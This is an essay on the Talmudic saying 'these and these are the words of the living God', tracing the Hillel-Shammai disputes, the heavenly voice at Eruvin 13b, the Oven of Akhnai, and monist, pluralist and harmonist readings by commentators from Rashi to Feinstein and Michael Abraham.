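# "These and these are the words of the living God": the Talmud on disagreement, truth and decision

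## The dispute between the schools of Hillel and Shammai and the voice that ended it

"These and these are the words of the living God" comes from a story in the Babylonian Talmud (tractate Eruvin, page 13b), a huge collection of law, argument and story that rabbis in Babylonia built up from about the third century to the seventh. In the story, two schools of rabbis have argued for years over whose rulings are law. A heavenly voice (*bat kol* in Hebrew), which announces God's judgment and ranks below prophecy, tells them that both schools' teachings are God's words, and that the law follows one of them.

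The schools are named after Hillel and Shammai, two teachers from around the start of the Common Era. Rovner (2014), in *Hillel and the Bat Qol*, dates Hillel to about 30 BCE to 20 CE. Later legend made the two men opposites. *Hillel and Shammai*, on the online Jewish library Sefaria, reprints one such tale. A gentile offers to convert if someone will teach him the whole Torah while he stands on one foot. Shammai pushes him away with a builder's measuring stick. Hillel converts him, tells him not to do to others what he himself hates, and sends him to study the rest.

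The followers of Hillel and Shammai, known as the House of Hillel and the House of Shammai, disagreed for generations about halakha, which means both Jewish law as a whole and the binding rule on a given question. Many of their disputes look small from outside. For example, during the eight nights of Hanukkah, the House of Shammai lit eight lights on the first night and one fewer each night after, while the House of Hillel started with one and worked up to eight. Rabbis recorded such disputes in the Mishnah, which they edited in the early third century, and in its companion, the Tosefta. The Jerusalem Talmud, made in Palestine, and the Babylonian Talmud are later works that discuss the Mishnah at length.

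### The passage step by step

Rabbi Abba tells the story in the name of Shmuel, a Babylonian rabbi of the third century. For three years the two Houses disagreed, each insisting that the halakha followed its own view. Then a heavenly voice declared, in the translation in Sefaria's *Eruvin*, "Both these and those are the words of the living God", and added that the halakha follows the House of Hillel. Three years is much too short to cover the whole rivalry, and Shmuel doesn't mention any particular question of law. The schools are fighting here over whose rulings count.

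The Talmud's anonymous editors then ask why, if both are God's words, the House of Hillel earned the right to have the halakha fixed their way. Their answer concerns the school's conduct rather than who argued better. The House of Hillel, they say, were easygoing and put up with insults, and they taught the House of Shammai's statements along with their own, even putting Shammai's first.

According to Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, teaching the other side's statements meant having to explain its evidence. His comment, in Sefaria's *Eiruvin 13b*, uses a dispute about the Shema, a set of biblical verses that Jews recite every evening and morning. The House of Shammai held that one should recline to say it in the evening and stand in the morning, because the Bible commands it "when you lie down and when you arise". The House of Hillel let people say it in any posture, relying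 on another phrase in the same verse, "when you are on the way". They also explained the phrase Shammai's school had cited, saying that it refers to the times of day when people usually lie down and get up.

The editors' own example concerns the autumn festival of Sukkot, when Jews eat their meals in a temporary booth. A man sits with his head and most of his body in the booth, but his table is in the house. The House of Shammai ruled that this does not fulfill the commandment of the booth, and the House of Hillel ruled that it does. Elsewhere in the Talmud, the rabbis explain the stricter view as a worry that he will follow his food into the house. The House of Hillel cited a visit by the elders of both schools to Rabbi Yohanan ben ha-Horanit, whom they found sitting in just this way. The House of Shammai answered that the visit supported their own view, because the elders had told him that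 if this was his habit, he had never in his life fulfilled the commandment.

The House of Hillel tell the story of the visit, and they name their rivals first, saying "the elders of the House of Shammai and the elders of the House of ...". The editors draw several morals from this, including that God raises up whoever humbles himself and that greatness runs away from whoever chases it.

Word order is pretty thin evidence of character, especially since the Mishnah usually lists the House of Shammai first anyway. The end of the example seems more telling. Oren points out in *Argumentation and Its Limits*, a close reading of the page, that the House of Shammai also get the last word. They flatly rebut the House of Hillel's precedent, and the text gives no reply from the House of Hillel. If people on Hillel's side handed this exchange down, they kept the part that damaged their own case.

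The voice makes two claims, which terms from Hayes's *Theoretical Pluralism in the Talmud* help distinguish. A rule is *valid* if it comes from a recognized authority by a recognized procedure. It is *authentic* if its content meets some standard of truth, which for the rabbis means that it conforms to God's will. Hayes argues that a rule can be one without being the other. When the rabbis establish a rule as halakha, that proves they regard it as valid, but not that they think it authentic. In these terms, the voice's declaration treats the views of both Houses as authentic, while its ruling makes only the House of Hillel's binding. If the voice had said that the House of Hillel was right and the House of Shammai wrong, the editors would not have needed to ask why Hillel won.

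### Where the saying came from

The Jerusalem Talmud has the same saying, in a much harsher setting. In the Mishnah there, Rabbi Tarfon was traveling and lay down by the road to recite the evening Shema in the House of Shammai's way, which put him in danger from robbers. His colleagues told him he would have deserved any harm that came to him, since he had gone against the House of Hillel.

In the discussion that follows, in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Berakhot.1.4*, one rabbi argues that if Rabbi Tarfon had skipped the Shema altogether, he would merely have failed to carry out a commandment. By saying it Shammai's way he came to deserve death, as in the verse about the man who breaches a fence and is bitten by a snake. Other rabbis say that before the heavenly voice, a person could follow either House, provided he took both its lenient and its strict rulings. After the voice, the halakha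 always follows the House of Hillel, and whoever transgresses their rulings "merits death". The saying "these and these are the words of the living God" appears only after this, as the proof text, so the ruling Rabbi Tarfon followed was also the words of the living God, but that did not excuse him.

In *These and Those Are the Words of the Living God, but …*, the first full-length article on the saying, Simon-Shoshan (2021) bases a history of it on this contrast. Simon-Shoshan argues that someone reworked an earlier passage of the Tosefta into the saying around the time the Mishnah was completed or soon after. The rabbis of the Jerusalem Talmud cited the saying for its ruling in favor of Hillel and gave little weight to the declaration. The rabbis of the Babylonian Talmud embraced both halves and placed them in the larger story that gives them a moral point.

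Some Tosefta material does sound like a first draft of the saying. According to one teaching there, which the Babylonian Talmud quotes at Eruvin 6b, the halakha always follows the House of Hillel, but anyone who wants to follow the House of Shammai may do so. Whoever picks the lenient rulings of both Houses is wicked, and whoever picks the strict rulings of both is a fool walking in darkness. Like the later saying, this teaching makes one school's rulings the law and leaves the other school some standing. If the saying did grow out of a text like this, the revision elevated the House of Shammai's teaching to the word of God but removed the permission to follow it.

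Another Tosefta passage addresses a discouraged student who wonders why he should study at all if one House declares a thing impure and the other declares it pure. The answer, in the translation on Sefaria, is that "one Shepherd" gave all these words, so the student should "make for your heart chambers within chambers" and bring in the words of both Houses. Early rabbis evidently didn't have one settled attitude to disagreement, since a different Tosefta teaching (Hagigah 2:9) treats it as a failure of schooling, tracing the disputes to students of Hillel and Shammai who had not trained long enough under their masters.

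Several scholars think that real approval of disagreement came later than any of this. Daniel Boyarin, a historian of ancient Judaism, connects it with power. He argues in *Border Lines* (2004) that the rabbis had won by the fifth century. Everyone who might have caused serious dissent was by then outside the community, so those inside could safely picture themselves as "the ultimate democrats and meritocrats". *Rabbinic Polysemy* (Yadin-Israel, 2014), a short article, defends Boyarin's dating. It argues that the idea of a text with many legitimate meanings arose only after the age of the Mishnah, and it attributes the clear statement of that idea at Eruvin 13b to the Babylonian Talmud's anonymous layer.

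That layer matters for the dating. Rubenstein, a specialist in how editors composed the Talmud, explains that critical study of the work starts from two kinds of material: short sayings in the names of particular rabbis, from about 200 to 450, and anonymous discussion that comments on and argues about them. Most academic scholars consider the anonymous material later.

Boyarin and Yadin-Israel look wrong about the sentence itself. Fraade (2014), in *Response to Azzan Yadin-Israel on Rabbinic Polysemy*, points to three places where the Jerusalem Talmud cites an earlier, less developed version as a teaching from the age of the Mishnah. Late Babylonian editors can't have invented a sentence that was already circulating in Palestine. Even in Eruvin, the sentence is attributed to Shmuel. The anonymous part begins with the question of why Hillel won, and Oren notes that the answer about humility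 is missing from the Jerusalem Talmud.

But much of Boyarin's case still holds. The rabbis who quoted the saying in Palestine showed no interest in the half that affirms both schools, and it was the Babylonian editors who reflected on it. Fraade also warns against reading too much into the Babylonian version. There, "these and these" refers to the rulings of the two Houses, and only later readers turned it into a general principle about disagreement.

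Nobody can date the voice as an event, though rabbis and scholars have tried. Rabbi Yohanan, a leading rabbi of third-century Palestine, placed it at Yavneh, the town where the rabbis regrouped after the Romans destroyed Jerusalem in 70. The notes to Sefaria's translation of the Jerusalem Talmud put it close to the Bar Kokhba revolt of the 130s, on the ground that it must have come after Rabbi Tarfon's night on the road, since a man of his stature would not have defied a divine pronouncement. That takes the story rather literally. Oren remarks that the House of Shammai seem to have faded out by the time Jerusalem fell. If so, the story of the voice may present the end of a slow victory as a single scene.

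### Why the rabbis obeyed this voice and defied another

The Talmud's most famous story about heavenly voices, the Oven of Akhnai (Bava Metzia 59b), is also set in Yavneh, but in this one the rabbis reject the voice. Rabbi Eliezer and his colleagues disagree about a clay oven cut into rings with sand between them. Rabbi Eliezer holds that it cannot become ritually impure, and the others hold that it can. When his arguments fail to persuade them, he turns to miracles. A tree uproots itself, a water channel flows backward, and the walls of the study house begin to lean, but his colleagues do not accept any of this as proof. Then a heavenly voice announces that Rabbi Eliezer is right, and Rabbi Joshua answers with a phrase from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." God has already given the Torah, which requires judges to follow the majority. When God hears of this, God laughs and says, "My children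 have defeated me."

After the laugh, where retellings often stop, the majority bans Rabbi Eliezer, and his grief brings disaster, including the death of Rabban Gamliel, the head of the rabbis at Yavneh. God's intervention settles the dispute between the two Houses in Eruvin 13b but is ineffective here, and Oren takes this contrast as a sign of unease among the late editors. In *The Tradition vs. Individual Talent*, Simon-Shoshan (2022) groups the Oven with other Yavneh stories about who gets to decide the law, and whether by argument, by majority or by inherited tradition. Simon-Shoshan reports Boyarin's reading of these stories, in which the skilled arguers win.

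Hayes reads the story of the oven as a clear case of an authentic ruling losing to a valid one. God endorses Rabbi Eliezer's view, but the majority votes against it, so the opposing view becomes halakha. This makes Eruvin 13b awkward, because it is hard to see how a voice from heaven could settle the whole rivalry between two schools if another couldn't settle the status of one oven.

At Eruvin 6b the Talmud's editors try to make sense of the teaching that the halakha always follows Hillel and yet anyone may follow Shammai. They give two solutions and don't choose between them. The first, which matches the Jerusalem Talmud's timeline, is that people could follow either school before the heavenly voice but only Hillel after it. The second is that the permission to follow Shammai also dates from after the voice, and comes from Rabbi Joshua, who rejected a heavenly voice in the dispute over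 the oven. He pays no attention to heavenly voices in matters of halakha, so for him the dispute between the schools is still open.

The best-known attempt to reconcile the two stories comes from the Tosafot, the medieval commentators, mostly French and German, whose notes surround the text in printed Talmuds. In their comment on that page, they propose that the rabbis accepted the voice because they did not know whether the law should follow the House of Hillel, which had more members, or the House of Shammai, which had sharper minds. Majority rule could not settle this, because the rabbis doubted whether it applied. In the case of the oven, they were sure that the majority should decide, and the voice was asking them to abandon that rule.

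This answer is clever and structurally sound. It confines the voice to a job that no human procedure could do, and since the voice favored the larger school, it left majority rule in place. The rest of page 13b also gives the answer some support. Just before the story of the two Houses, Rabbi Aha bar Hanina asks why the halakha does not follow Rabbi Meir, a man without equal in his generation. He answers that Rabbi Meir argued so well that the impure was pure and the pure impure that his colleagues could never fully understand his thinking. Rabbi Meir's student Sumakhus had forty-eight reasons for every ruling of impurity and as many for every ruling of purity. A student at Yavneh could produce a hundred and fifty arguments that a creeping animal is pure, though the Torah plainly calls it impure. Whoever arranged this page was worried about how to reach a ruling when brilliant scholars can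 argue well for either side.

Shmuel doesn't say in his story that one House was bigger or the other sharper, which weakens this explanation. The Tosafot brought the point in from outside the story to make two stories agree, but the people who first told those stories may simply have disagreed about heavenly voices. Rabbi Joshua's position at Eruvin 6b suggests that some of them did.

### The vote on whether humans should exist

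Right after the morals about humility, the editors add one more dispute between the Houses. For two and a half years they argued over whether it would have been better for human beings if God had never created them. They took a vote and concluded that it would have been better, but that now that humans exist, they should examine what they have done. In another version, they should scrutinize what they are about to do.

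The text doesn't specify which House held which view. Oren assigns the gloomy one to the House of Shammai, partly because the text names that House first and gives the gloomy view first, and partly because the school had a reputation for severity. Both reasons are reasonable but weak. If Oren is right, the House of Shammai won this vote, which appears a few lines after the passage in which heaven rules for the House of Hillel.

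No voice intervenes this time, and the editors don't add that both answers are the words of the living God. Perhaps nothing required the schools to settle the question. People who disagree about the booth have to decide where to put the table, but people who disagree about whether existence is a misfortune or a gift can still act the same way. The vote settled which view would stand as the conclusion, and the losing side could follow the instruction attached to it without changing its mind.

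## How opposite rulings can both be the words of God

The House of Hillel lights one lamp on the first night of Hanukkah and adds one each night, while the House of Shammai starts with eight and removes one each night. On the third night, for example, the first school lights three lamps and the second lights six. The numbers are never equal, so nobody can obey both schools on any night. According to one explanation in the Talmud (Shabbat 21b), the House of Shammai counts the days still to come, and the House of Hillel counts the days that have already arrived. The heavenly voice called both schools' rulings God's words and then told everyone to follow the House of Hillel.

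The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, in *Is Jewish Law Pluralistic?*, asks how two opposing rulings can both be God's words and, if they are, what it means to rule for one of them. David Shatz, in *The Jewish Political Tradition*, asks the first question more bluntly, "What kind of God says contradictory things?"

Three claims can't all be true: both schools' rulings are God's words, whatever God says about the law is true, and the rulings contradict each other. Anyone explaining the declaration has to weaken at least one of them.

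### The fly and the hair

The saying appears only one other time in the Babylonian Talmud, at Gittin 6b, where it concerns a biblical story rather than a legal ruling. In the Book of Judges, a man's concubine leaves him, and his attempt to bring her home ends in her death at Gibeah and a civil war. Two rabbis disagreed about what had first made him so angry with her. In the translation in Sefaria's *Un-civil Wars*, Rabbi Evyatar says the man found a fly in the food she had made, and Rabbi Yonatan says he found a hair.

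Rabbi Evyatar later meets the prophet Elijah and asks what God is doing. Elijah says that God is studying the episode of the concubine and saying, "Evyatar, My son, says this and Yonatan, My son, says that." Rabbi Evyatar asks, "God forbid, is there uncertainty before Heaven?" Elijah answers that both these and those are the words of the living God, because the man found a fly and let it pass, then found a hair and took offense. Later rabbis explained why the hair was worse. Rav Yehuda said that it was on the woman's body, where it might injure the man. Others said that both were in the dish, but that the fly had fallen in by accident and the hair was there through carelessness.

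Rabbi Evyatar's question and Elijah's answer both assume that there is a fact about what happened and that God knows it. Elijah resolves the disagreement by telling a longer story in which each rabbi has one of the details right. But Rabbi Yonatan is right about the point they were actually disputing, which was what made the man angry. This is a little awkward for the Talmud's editors, who tell the story to prove that God agreed with Rabbi Evyatar.

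*Contemporary Halakhic Problems*, a work on Jewish law, cites Gittin 6b for the principle that when scholars draw conflicting conclusions from the same sources, "Both are correct!" The citation is odd because nobody on that page affirms a contradiction. When the Tosafot discussed whether God created the world in Tishrei, in the autumn, or in Nisan, in the spring, they used the saying much as Elijah did. Bednarsh reports in *Halakhic Pluralism (2)* that they proposed that God planned the world in Tishrei and made it in Nisan.

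Some disputes about the past can't be resolved by a longer story in which both sides are right. One biblical proof makes the altar sixty cubits and another makes it twenty, but there was only one altar. A reader commenting on Abraham's article quotes a medieval gloss which says that "these and these" means the verses can support either scholar's interpretation, though the altar certainly had only one size. For questions of fact, then, the gloss's author gave "the words of the living God" a weaker meaning, something like "a fair reading of scripture". The dispute over Hanukkah lamps involves no such physical fact, and commentators have explained it in very different ways.

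### If only one school was right

In his book *The Open Canon*, the philosopher Avi Sagi sorts interpretations of the saying into monist, pluralist and harmonist. Monists believe every legal question has one true answer, so at most one school was right. Pluralists believe opposing rulings by qualified authorities can be equally true or equally valid. Harmonists believe that each side grasps part of one truth, and that whoever rules has to weigh the parts.

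Monists can easily explain the second half of the voice's statement, that the law follows the House of Hillel. They hold that the House of Hillel was right, which is how Joseph Karo, the sixteenth-century codifier of Jewish law, understood it. To explain the first half, monists have to find some lesser sense in which the losing side's view is God's word.

Haim Joseph David Azulai, an eighteenth-century scholar usually called the Chida, passed on one interpretation in which the two views are not both true, but "light is never distinguishable except by contrast with the dark," as a collection of sources from the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jerusalem research center, puts it. An anonymous fifteenth-century writer in the same collection says that God gave us conflicting theories so that we would understand the true one better. On this view, God wants three lamps on the third night, and comparing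 them with the House of Shammai's six helps us see that the lamps are meant to show how much of the festival has arrived.

*Netivot ha-Mishpat*, a commentary on Jewish civil law, explains in more detail how error helps. *Elu Va-Elu Divre Elokim Hayyim* (1992), an article in the Orthodox journal *Tradition*, quotes its comparison of a beginning scholar to a diver looking for jewels. At first the diver mostly brings up worthless stones. By studying them he learns how they differ from jewels, and because he throws them away, fewer are left to confuse him on the next dive. The sixteenth-century rabbi Samuel de Uceda made a related point about courts. Under rabbinic law, a majority of the judges can convict someone of a capital crime, but if they all vote to convict, the accused goes free. Uceda explains that when nobody has argued the other side, all the judges may be making the same mistake.

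These are good reasons to preserve a mistaken view, but they don't explain why anyone would call it the word of God. The *Tradition* article also objects that the benefits of debate, though real, don't justify such striking language.

Naftali Zvi Yehuda Berlin, who led the Lithuanian academy at Volozhin in the nineteenth century, distinguished between kinds of rejected opinion. The *Tradition* article explains his distinction with two examples. The Torah bars Ammonites from marrying into Israel, and the rabbis decided that this applies only to the men. The opposite view is worthless once we know it is wrong. But when Rabbi Eliezer ruled that people must say the evening Shema in the first third of the night, he was wrong about the deadline but made an important observation, that "when you lie down" can refer to the time when people go to bed rather than the whole time they are asleep. His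 opinion therefore keeps some of the "light of Torah". The distinction is sensible, but it fits the passage badly, because the voice praised the House of Shammai's rulings without distinguishing among them.

Moshe Feinstein, a leading authority on Jewish law in twentieth-century America, held that there is a single truth but gave more credit to the people who miss it. He began the introduction to his collected rulings, in the translation in Valley Beit Midrash's *Introduction to Igrot Moshe Feinstein* (2021), by admitting that great scholars had avoided practical questions because they feared they were not worthy to decide them. That fear makes sense if a wrong ruling is simply a failure. As Bednarsh summarizes it, Feinstein answered that only one opinion is correct in theory, but any opinion reached by properly applying the halakhic process is correct for practical purposes. A scholar who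 studied the question honestly and concluded that one should light six lamps would have ruled correctly in this practical sense, even if the true number was three.

In Hayes's terms from Section 1, Feinstein treats both rulings as valid but only one as authentic. The voice seems to do the reverse, since it calls both schools' views God's words but makes only one school's rulings binding. If "the words of the living God" just meant "valid in practice", the voice would have contradicted itself by then denying that validity to the House of Shammai's rulings.

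Feinstein could reply that both schools' rulings were valid when they were made, before the voice spoke. He also used the declaration in one of his responsa (written answers to legal questions) to argue that rejected opinions are fully equal to accepted ones for study, and for the blessing Jews say over it. He suggested that even God and the heavenly academy study them. This second use seems to fit the passage better, because the House of Hillel kept teaching the House of Shammai's rulings and the editors admired the Hillelites for it.

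### If God left the question open

The pluralist's favorite text is a comment on Eruvin 13b by the Ritva, Yom Tov Asevilli of Spain (thirteenth and fourteenth centuries). He reports that the rabbis of France asked how both sides could be speaking God's words when one forbids and the other permits. Their answer, which Sefaria's *112* gives in Hebrew and English, was that when Moses went up to receive the Torah, he saw forty-nine grounds for forbidding each thing and forty-nine for permitting it. When Moses asked God about this, God told him that the ruling would follow the decision of the sages of each generation.

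If we take this at face value, there was no fact in heaven about whether to light three lamps or six. Moses received grounds for both, and later scholars made three the right number by choosing it. Sagi's *Both are the Words of the Living God* (1995) analyzes this kind of position in detail and states its core claim as "in a given situation, more than one right answer is possible."

This would also explain how halakha can change. The Mishnah says that the rabbis recorded minority opinions so that a later court could rely on them. Samson of Sens, a French commentator, took this to mean that a minority opinion becomes law if most scholars of a later generation find its reasoning convincing. According to the *Tradition* article, he based this on the idea that Moses received the whole Torah with arguments pointing both ways. On that view, the later court can adopt the minority opinion without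 saying that its predecessors got the Torah wrong.

Abraham thinks a pluralist has to say that legal decisions are arbitrary, and that a ruling would then serve only to stop the Torah from splitting into two. But an essay from the Shalom Hartman Institute describes a less extreme pluralism, in which a judge has reasons for choosing one answer, but they aren't strong enough to show that the other is a mistake. Similarly, a family can have good reasons for moving to one town without any proof that the other town would have been wrong.

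Yair Bacharach, a seventeenth-century German rabbi, raised a stranger objection. He believed that impure things do real spiritual harm, so he asked what good it does for the sages to agree that an impure thing is pure. A doctor can't make poison safe by calling it medicine. He answered that impurity, unlike poison, does harm only because God finds it repugnant, so if God has left the decision to the sages, the thing they permit will do no harm. This answer is consistent, but it commits the pluralist to the much stronger claim that the sages' decision settles what the world is like, as well as what people should do.

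The Ritva's report is also hard to reconcile with Eruvin 13b, the page it is supposed to explain. In the report, God tells Moses that the sages of each generation will decide, but on that page a voice from heaven decides for them. A pluralist could borrow the Tosafot's idea that the sages were stuck because they didn't know whether numbers or sharpness should count, and say that the voice broke a tie between two equally good answers. That would at least explain why the editors gave the House of Hillel's good manners as the reason for its victory, since if neither school was closer to the truth, something else had to decide between them.

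The Ritva may not have been a pluralist. He says that the French rabbis' answer is right as a homily, but adds that there is also a secret reason "in the way of truth", a phrase for mystical teaching, which he doesn't explain. And Moses sees *grounds* on both sides, which doesn't mean that both conclusions are true. Bednarsh suggests that God might have left the decision to each generation because different sides of a complicated truth matter at different times. Abraham, too, denies that the report has to be pluralist. He thinks that of the traditional authorities Sagi discusses, only the kabbalist Meir ibn Gabbai might be a pluralist.

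Abraham may be too strict in reading Solomon Luria, the sixteenth-century Polish authority, as searching for a single truth by proofs. Perhaps Luria made rulings that way, but at least one passage of his sounds like pluralism. He wrote that every soul stood at Sinai and received the Torah through its own channel, so that when one scholar calls a thing pure and another calls it impure, each view is as good as if it had come from Moses.

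### If each school saw part of the truth

Judah Loew, the sixteenth-century rabbi of Prague known as the Maharal, thought that scholars disagree because the world itself is mixed. "Even if something is unclean, it must contain some element of cleanness," he wrote, as translated in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Controversy*, and a clean thing must contain some uncleanness. Because people's minds differ, each scholar grasps one element. Someone who rules on the case judges which element counts for more.

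Abraham, who defends a version of this view, illustrates it with the example of chocolate. One man opposes eating it because it makes people fat, and another favors eating it because it tastes good. Both reasons are true and compatible, but there is still only one right answer about whether to eat the chocolate, which depends on how much weight to give to health and to taste.

The Hanukkah dispute suits harmonists very well. On the third night, six days of the festival remain, counting the present one, and three have arrived. Both schools would accept both numbers, but they disagree about which one the lamps should display. As with the fly and the hair, a fuller description includes what both sides noticed. Here, though, it reconciles only the schools' reasons. Their rulings still conflict, and a decision is needed because someone has to light the lamps.

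Harmonists can also explain why the schools disagreed so consistently. Bednarsh describes the House of Hillel as spiritual optimists, who tended to notice what made a thing permissible, and the House of Shammai as pessimists, who noticed the danger in it. But if the right ruling depends on weighing these considerations correctly, the House of Shammai must have weighed them very badly to lose nearly every time. One of Abraham's readers raises this objection. Abraham replies that the House of Hillel was not always right, and that the House of Shammai sometimes had the better answer, but that if one needs a blanket rule, it is more reasonable to follow the House of Hillel.

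The Maharal's own position has a harder problem. Bednarsh notes that the Maharal applied "these and these are the words of the living God" only to disputes like those between the two Houses, where the two sides are exactly equal in strength. For disputes in general he relied on the teaching that all the scholars' words come from "one Shepherd". But if the two sides are equally strong, weighing them gives no reason to follow Hillel. The Maharal therefore seems to need a pluralist's explanation of the ruling in the one case where the heavenly voice spoke.

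Rashi had written something similar about five hundred years earlier, in a comment on Ketubot 57a. He explains that when two rabbis disagree about what a third person said, only one of them can be right. But when they disagree about the law and each gives his own reasoning, "nobody is lying". One can then say that both views are the words of the living God, because a slight change in circumstances can change which reason applies.

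Modern writers disagree about how to classify Rashi's explanation. The *Tradition* article counts him among the believers in multiple truths. The Hartman essay treats him as a monist, for whom the rejected view may be wrong in this case and right in a slightly different one. Bednarsh groups him with the Maharal. The disagreement is understandable, since Rashi says first that neither scholar is speaking falsely, and then that their reasons hold in different situations. Pluralism requires that two opposite rulings can both be true of the same case, but Rashi never says whether they can. His second point makes that claim unnecessary, so I would not class him as a pluralist.

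Rashi's idea works best for disputes where the details vary a lot from case to case. It works less well for the Hanukkah lamps, since it is hard to name a household that would be correct to count them down. According to a tradition that the Hartman essay quotes from Menashe of Ilya, a rabbi who died in 1831, halakha follows the House of Hillel because of the present state of the world, but it will follow the House of Shammai when most of the world is good. With that much larger change of circumstances, households would presumably count the lamps down.

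### Does the declaration apply to itself?

Commentators have argued for centuries about what the declaration means, and they are Torah scholars too. Abraham asks what happens if we apply the declaration to their argument. Pluralists say that all qualified scholars are right whenever they disagree, and monists deny this. If the pluralists are right, then the monists must be right as well, so the truth of pluralism implies that its denial is also true.

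The natural reply is that the rule need not cover itself. Abraham compares this to the theory of types, which the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead used to block paradoxes of self-reference by not letting a statement refer to statements on its own level. He accepts that the reply works logically but finds it arbitrary. He sees no reason why scholars who are right in all their other disputes would be wrong in this one, or why, if they can be wrong here, they couldn't be wrong elsewhere.

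I don't think the exemption is arbitrary. Abraham defines pluralism as a claim about *halakhic* views, and he treats whether halakha has one truth as a question about how the legal process works, not about what the law contains. Someone who interprets the declaration as a pluralist isn't ruling on how many lamps to light. Medieval commentators also limited the saying, though they had no paradox to escape. Rashi excluded disputes over who said what, and according to the gloss about the altar, it could not have had two sizes. The voice was talking about the rulings of two particular schools. So a pluralist about lamps can say that monists are mistaken about the declaration. The argument does refute the view that scholars are all correct no matter what they are arguing about, but a pluralist doesn't have to hold that view.

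Abraham goes further. To avoid saying that any of the great commentators erred, he argues that the declaration must have a single meaning that fits all of their interpretations, and that this meaning is the harmonist one. On this account, monists are describing the final ruling and harmonists the reasons behind it. But a monist already believes that great scholars make mistakes, so he has no need to reconcile them. Abraham doesn't quite keep to the reconciliation either, since he tells the reader who asked about it that the harmonist interpretation is correct and the monist and pluralist ones are mistaken. If commentators can be mistaken about the declaration, a pluralist can say that the harmonists are wrong.

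## Marriage between the schools and the modern case for pluralism

Whatever the declaration means, the two Houses had to live alongside each other while they disagreed. The Hanukkah dispute was easy to live with, since one family can light six lamps next door to a family that lights three. Marriage was much harder, because the Houses disagreed about who could marry whom.

### The dead man's other wife

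Biblical law normally forbids a man to marry his brother's wife, even after the brother has died. Deuteronomy makes an exception if the brother died childless. A surviving brother should then marry the widow, or release her through a ceremony called *halitza* so that she can marry someone else. But men could have several wives. Suppose Reuben and Simeon are brothers who have married two sisters, and Reuben has also married Hannah, who is unrelated to them. Reuben dies childless. Simeon can't marry the widow who is his wife's sister. Can he marry Hannah?

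The House of Shammai said he could marry Hannah, and had to release her if he didn't want to. The House of Hillel said the sister's exemption covered Hannah too. The ordinary ban on marrying a brother's wife therefore still applied to her, and she could marry any other man without a release ceremony. One rabbi in the Talmud traces the dispute to the word "outside" in Deuteronomy 25:5, which, in the translation on Sefaria, forbids the dead man's wife to marry "outside" to a stranger. The House of Shammai thought the word described a wife from outside the surviving brother's family, like Hannah, while the House of Hillel thought it described where a widow may not marry.

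Whichever ruling Hannah follows, the other school will find fault with her children. If she marries Simeon, then according to the House of Hillel the couple have committed a sin for which God cuts people off, and their children are *mamzerim*, whom most other Jews may not marry. If she marries a stranger without the ceremony, then according to the House of Shammai she has broken a lesser prohibition, and her children's lineage is flawed but they are not mamzerim. So the House of Hillel had more to fear from marriages between the schools.

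Yet according to the Mishnah (Yevamot 1:4), neither school refrained from marrying women from the other. They also used each other's utensils, although they disagreed about which objects were ritually pure. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.4.8*, which covers a parallel passage, places this "amongst the most powerful statements of pluralism in the Rabbinic tradition". On the simplest reading, according to My Jewish Learning's *Yevamot 14*, the House of Hillel accepted the House of Shammai's judgment about the status of Shammaite families. A Hillelite father would then have let his daughter marry Hannah and Simeon's son, although Hillelite law made the young man a mamzer.

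The rabbis of the Talmud found this hard to believe. In the discussion translated in Hadran's *Yevamot 14*, Rav and Resh Lakish say that the House of Shammai never acted on its ruling, so there were no such children. Rabbi Yohanan disagrees, as does Shmuel, who handed down the story of the heavenly voice. To explain how the schools could still intermarry, the Talmud's editors propose that the House of Shammai would tell the House of Hillel about any problem case, which would then withdraw from the match. They find support in the report about utensils. A pot that was pure for one school could be impure for the other, so a Hillelite could safely borrow it only if its owner warned him.

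If the editors are right, the schools intermarried in general but not when their rulings clashed. The Hillelites still thought Hannah's son was a mamzer, so they turned him down. Her family had the harder task, because they had to volunteer a fact that they didn't consider a defect and that could lose their son a match. An early teaching on the same page says the two schools treated each other with affection and friendship, in keeping with the verse "Love truth and peace".

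The editors lived centuries later and were trying to resolve a contradiction, so their explanation is weak evidence of what families did. The Mishnah doesn't mention warnings, but it doesn't give any other reason for the marriages either, and people can marry their neighbors without deciding that the neighbors' law is true. At least one early rabbi, Yohanan ben Nuri, complained, in Sefaria's translation, that whichever school people followed, the other would find fault with the child. He proposed that every woman in Hannah's position go through the release ceremony and marry none of the brothers. If warnings had reliably solved the problem, he would have had little reason to suggest this.

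Rabbis seem to have been more relaxed about differences between towns. They read a verse in Deuteronomy, "You shall not cut yourselves", as a ban on splitting into factions, but disagreed about its scope. Abaye, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, applied it to two courts in one city that ruled differently. His colleague Rava applied it only to a single court whose members were split. Hadran also gives the Talmud's examples of local practice. People in Rabbi Yose the Galilean's town ate poultry with milk, which other rabbis prohibited. Rabbi Abbahu would move a burned-out lamp on the Sabbath in one town but not in another, out of respect for the rabbi there, who forbade it. He thought moving the lamp was permissible in both places and explained this to his servant to avoid confusing him.

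### When following Shammai was an offense

Rabbi Tarfon's colleagues showed him much less sympathy after he risked meeting robbers to recite the evening Shema Shammai's way. OU Torah's *Brachos 1:3-4* points out that the House of Hillel also allowed lying down, so he had fulfilled the commandment by both schools' standards. His colleagues objected that he had gone out of his way to follow Shammai.

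Two other rabbis had a similar clash at dinner, in a story (Berakhot 11a) translated in Posen Library's *Conflicting Interpretations of the Law*. Rabbi Ishmael was reclining and Rabbi Elazar ben Azariah was sitting upright. When the time came for the Shema, Rabbi Elazar lay down and Rabbi Ishmael sat up. Rabbi Elazar was annoyed, but Rabbi Ishmael answered that he was following the House of Hillel, and that if their students saw both of them lying down, they might fix the law for generations according to Shammai.

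Sefaria's *Jewish Law and the Politics of Disagreement* brings together three opinions from the same page of Talmud about someone who follows the House of Shammai here. Rav Yehezkel taught that whoever acts according to either school "has acted", meaning the act counts. Rav Yosef said that whoever follows Shammai has accomplished nothing. Rav Nahman bar Yitzhak said that such a person deserves death, and cited Rabbi Tarfon's case.

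Rav Yosef's proof is the rebuke that the elders of the House of Shammai gave the man whose table stood outside his festival booth. Rashi explains that if the House of Shammai wouldn't recognize an act done Hillel's way, we can infer that the House of Hillel wouldn't recognize one done Shammai's way. Eruvin 13b uses the same exchange to illustrate the House of Hillel's humility, while Rav Yosef uses it as evidence that neither school recognized acts done the other's way.

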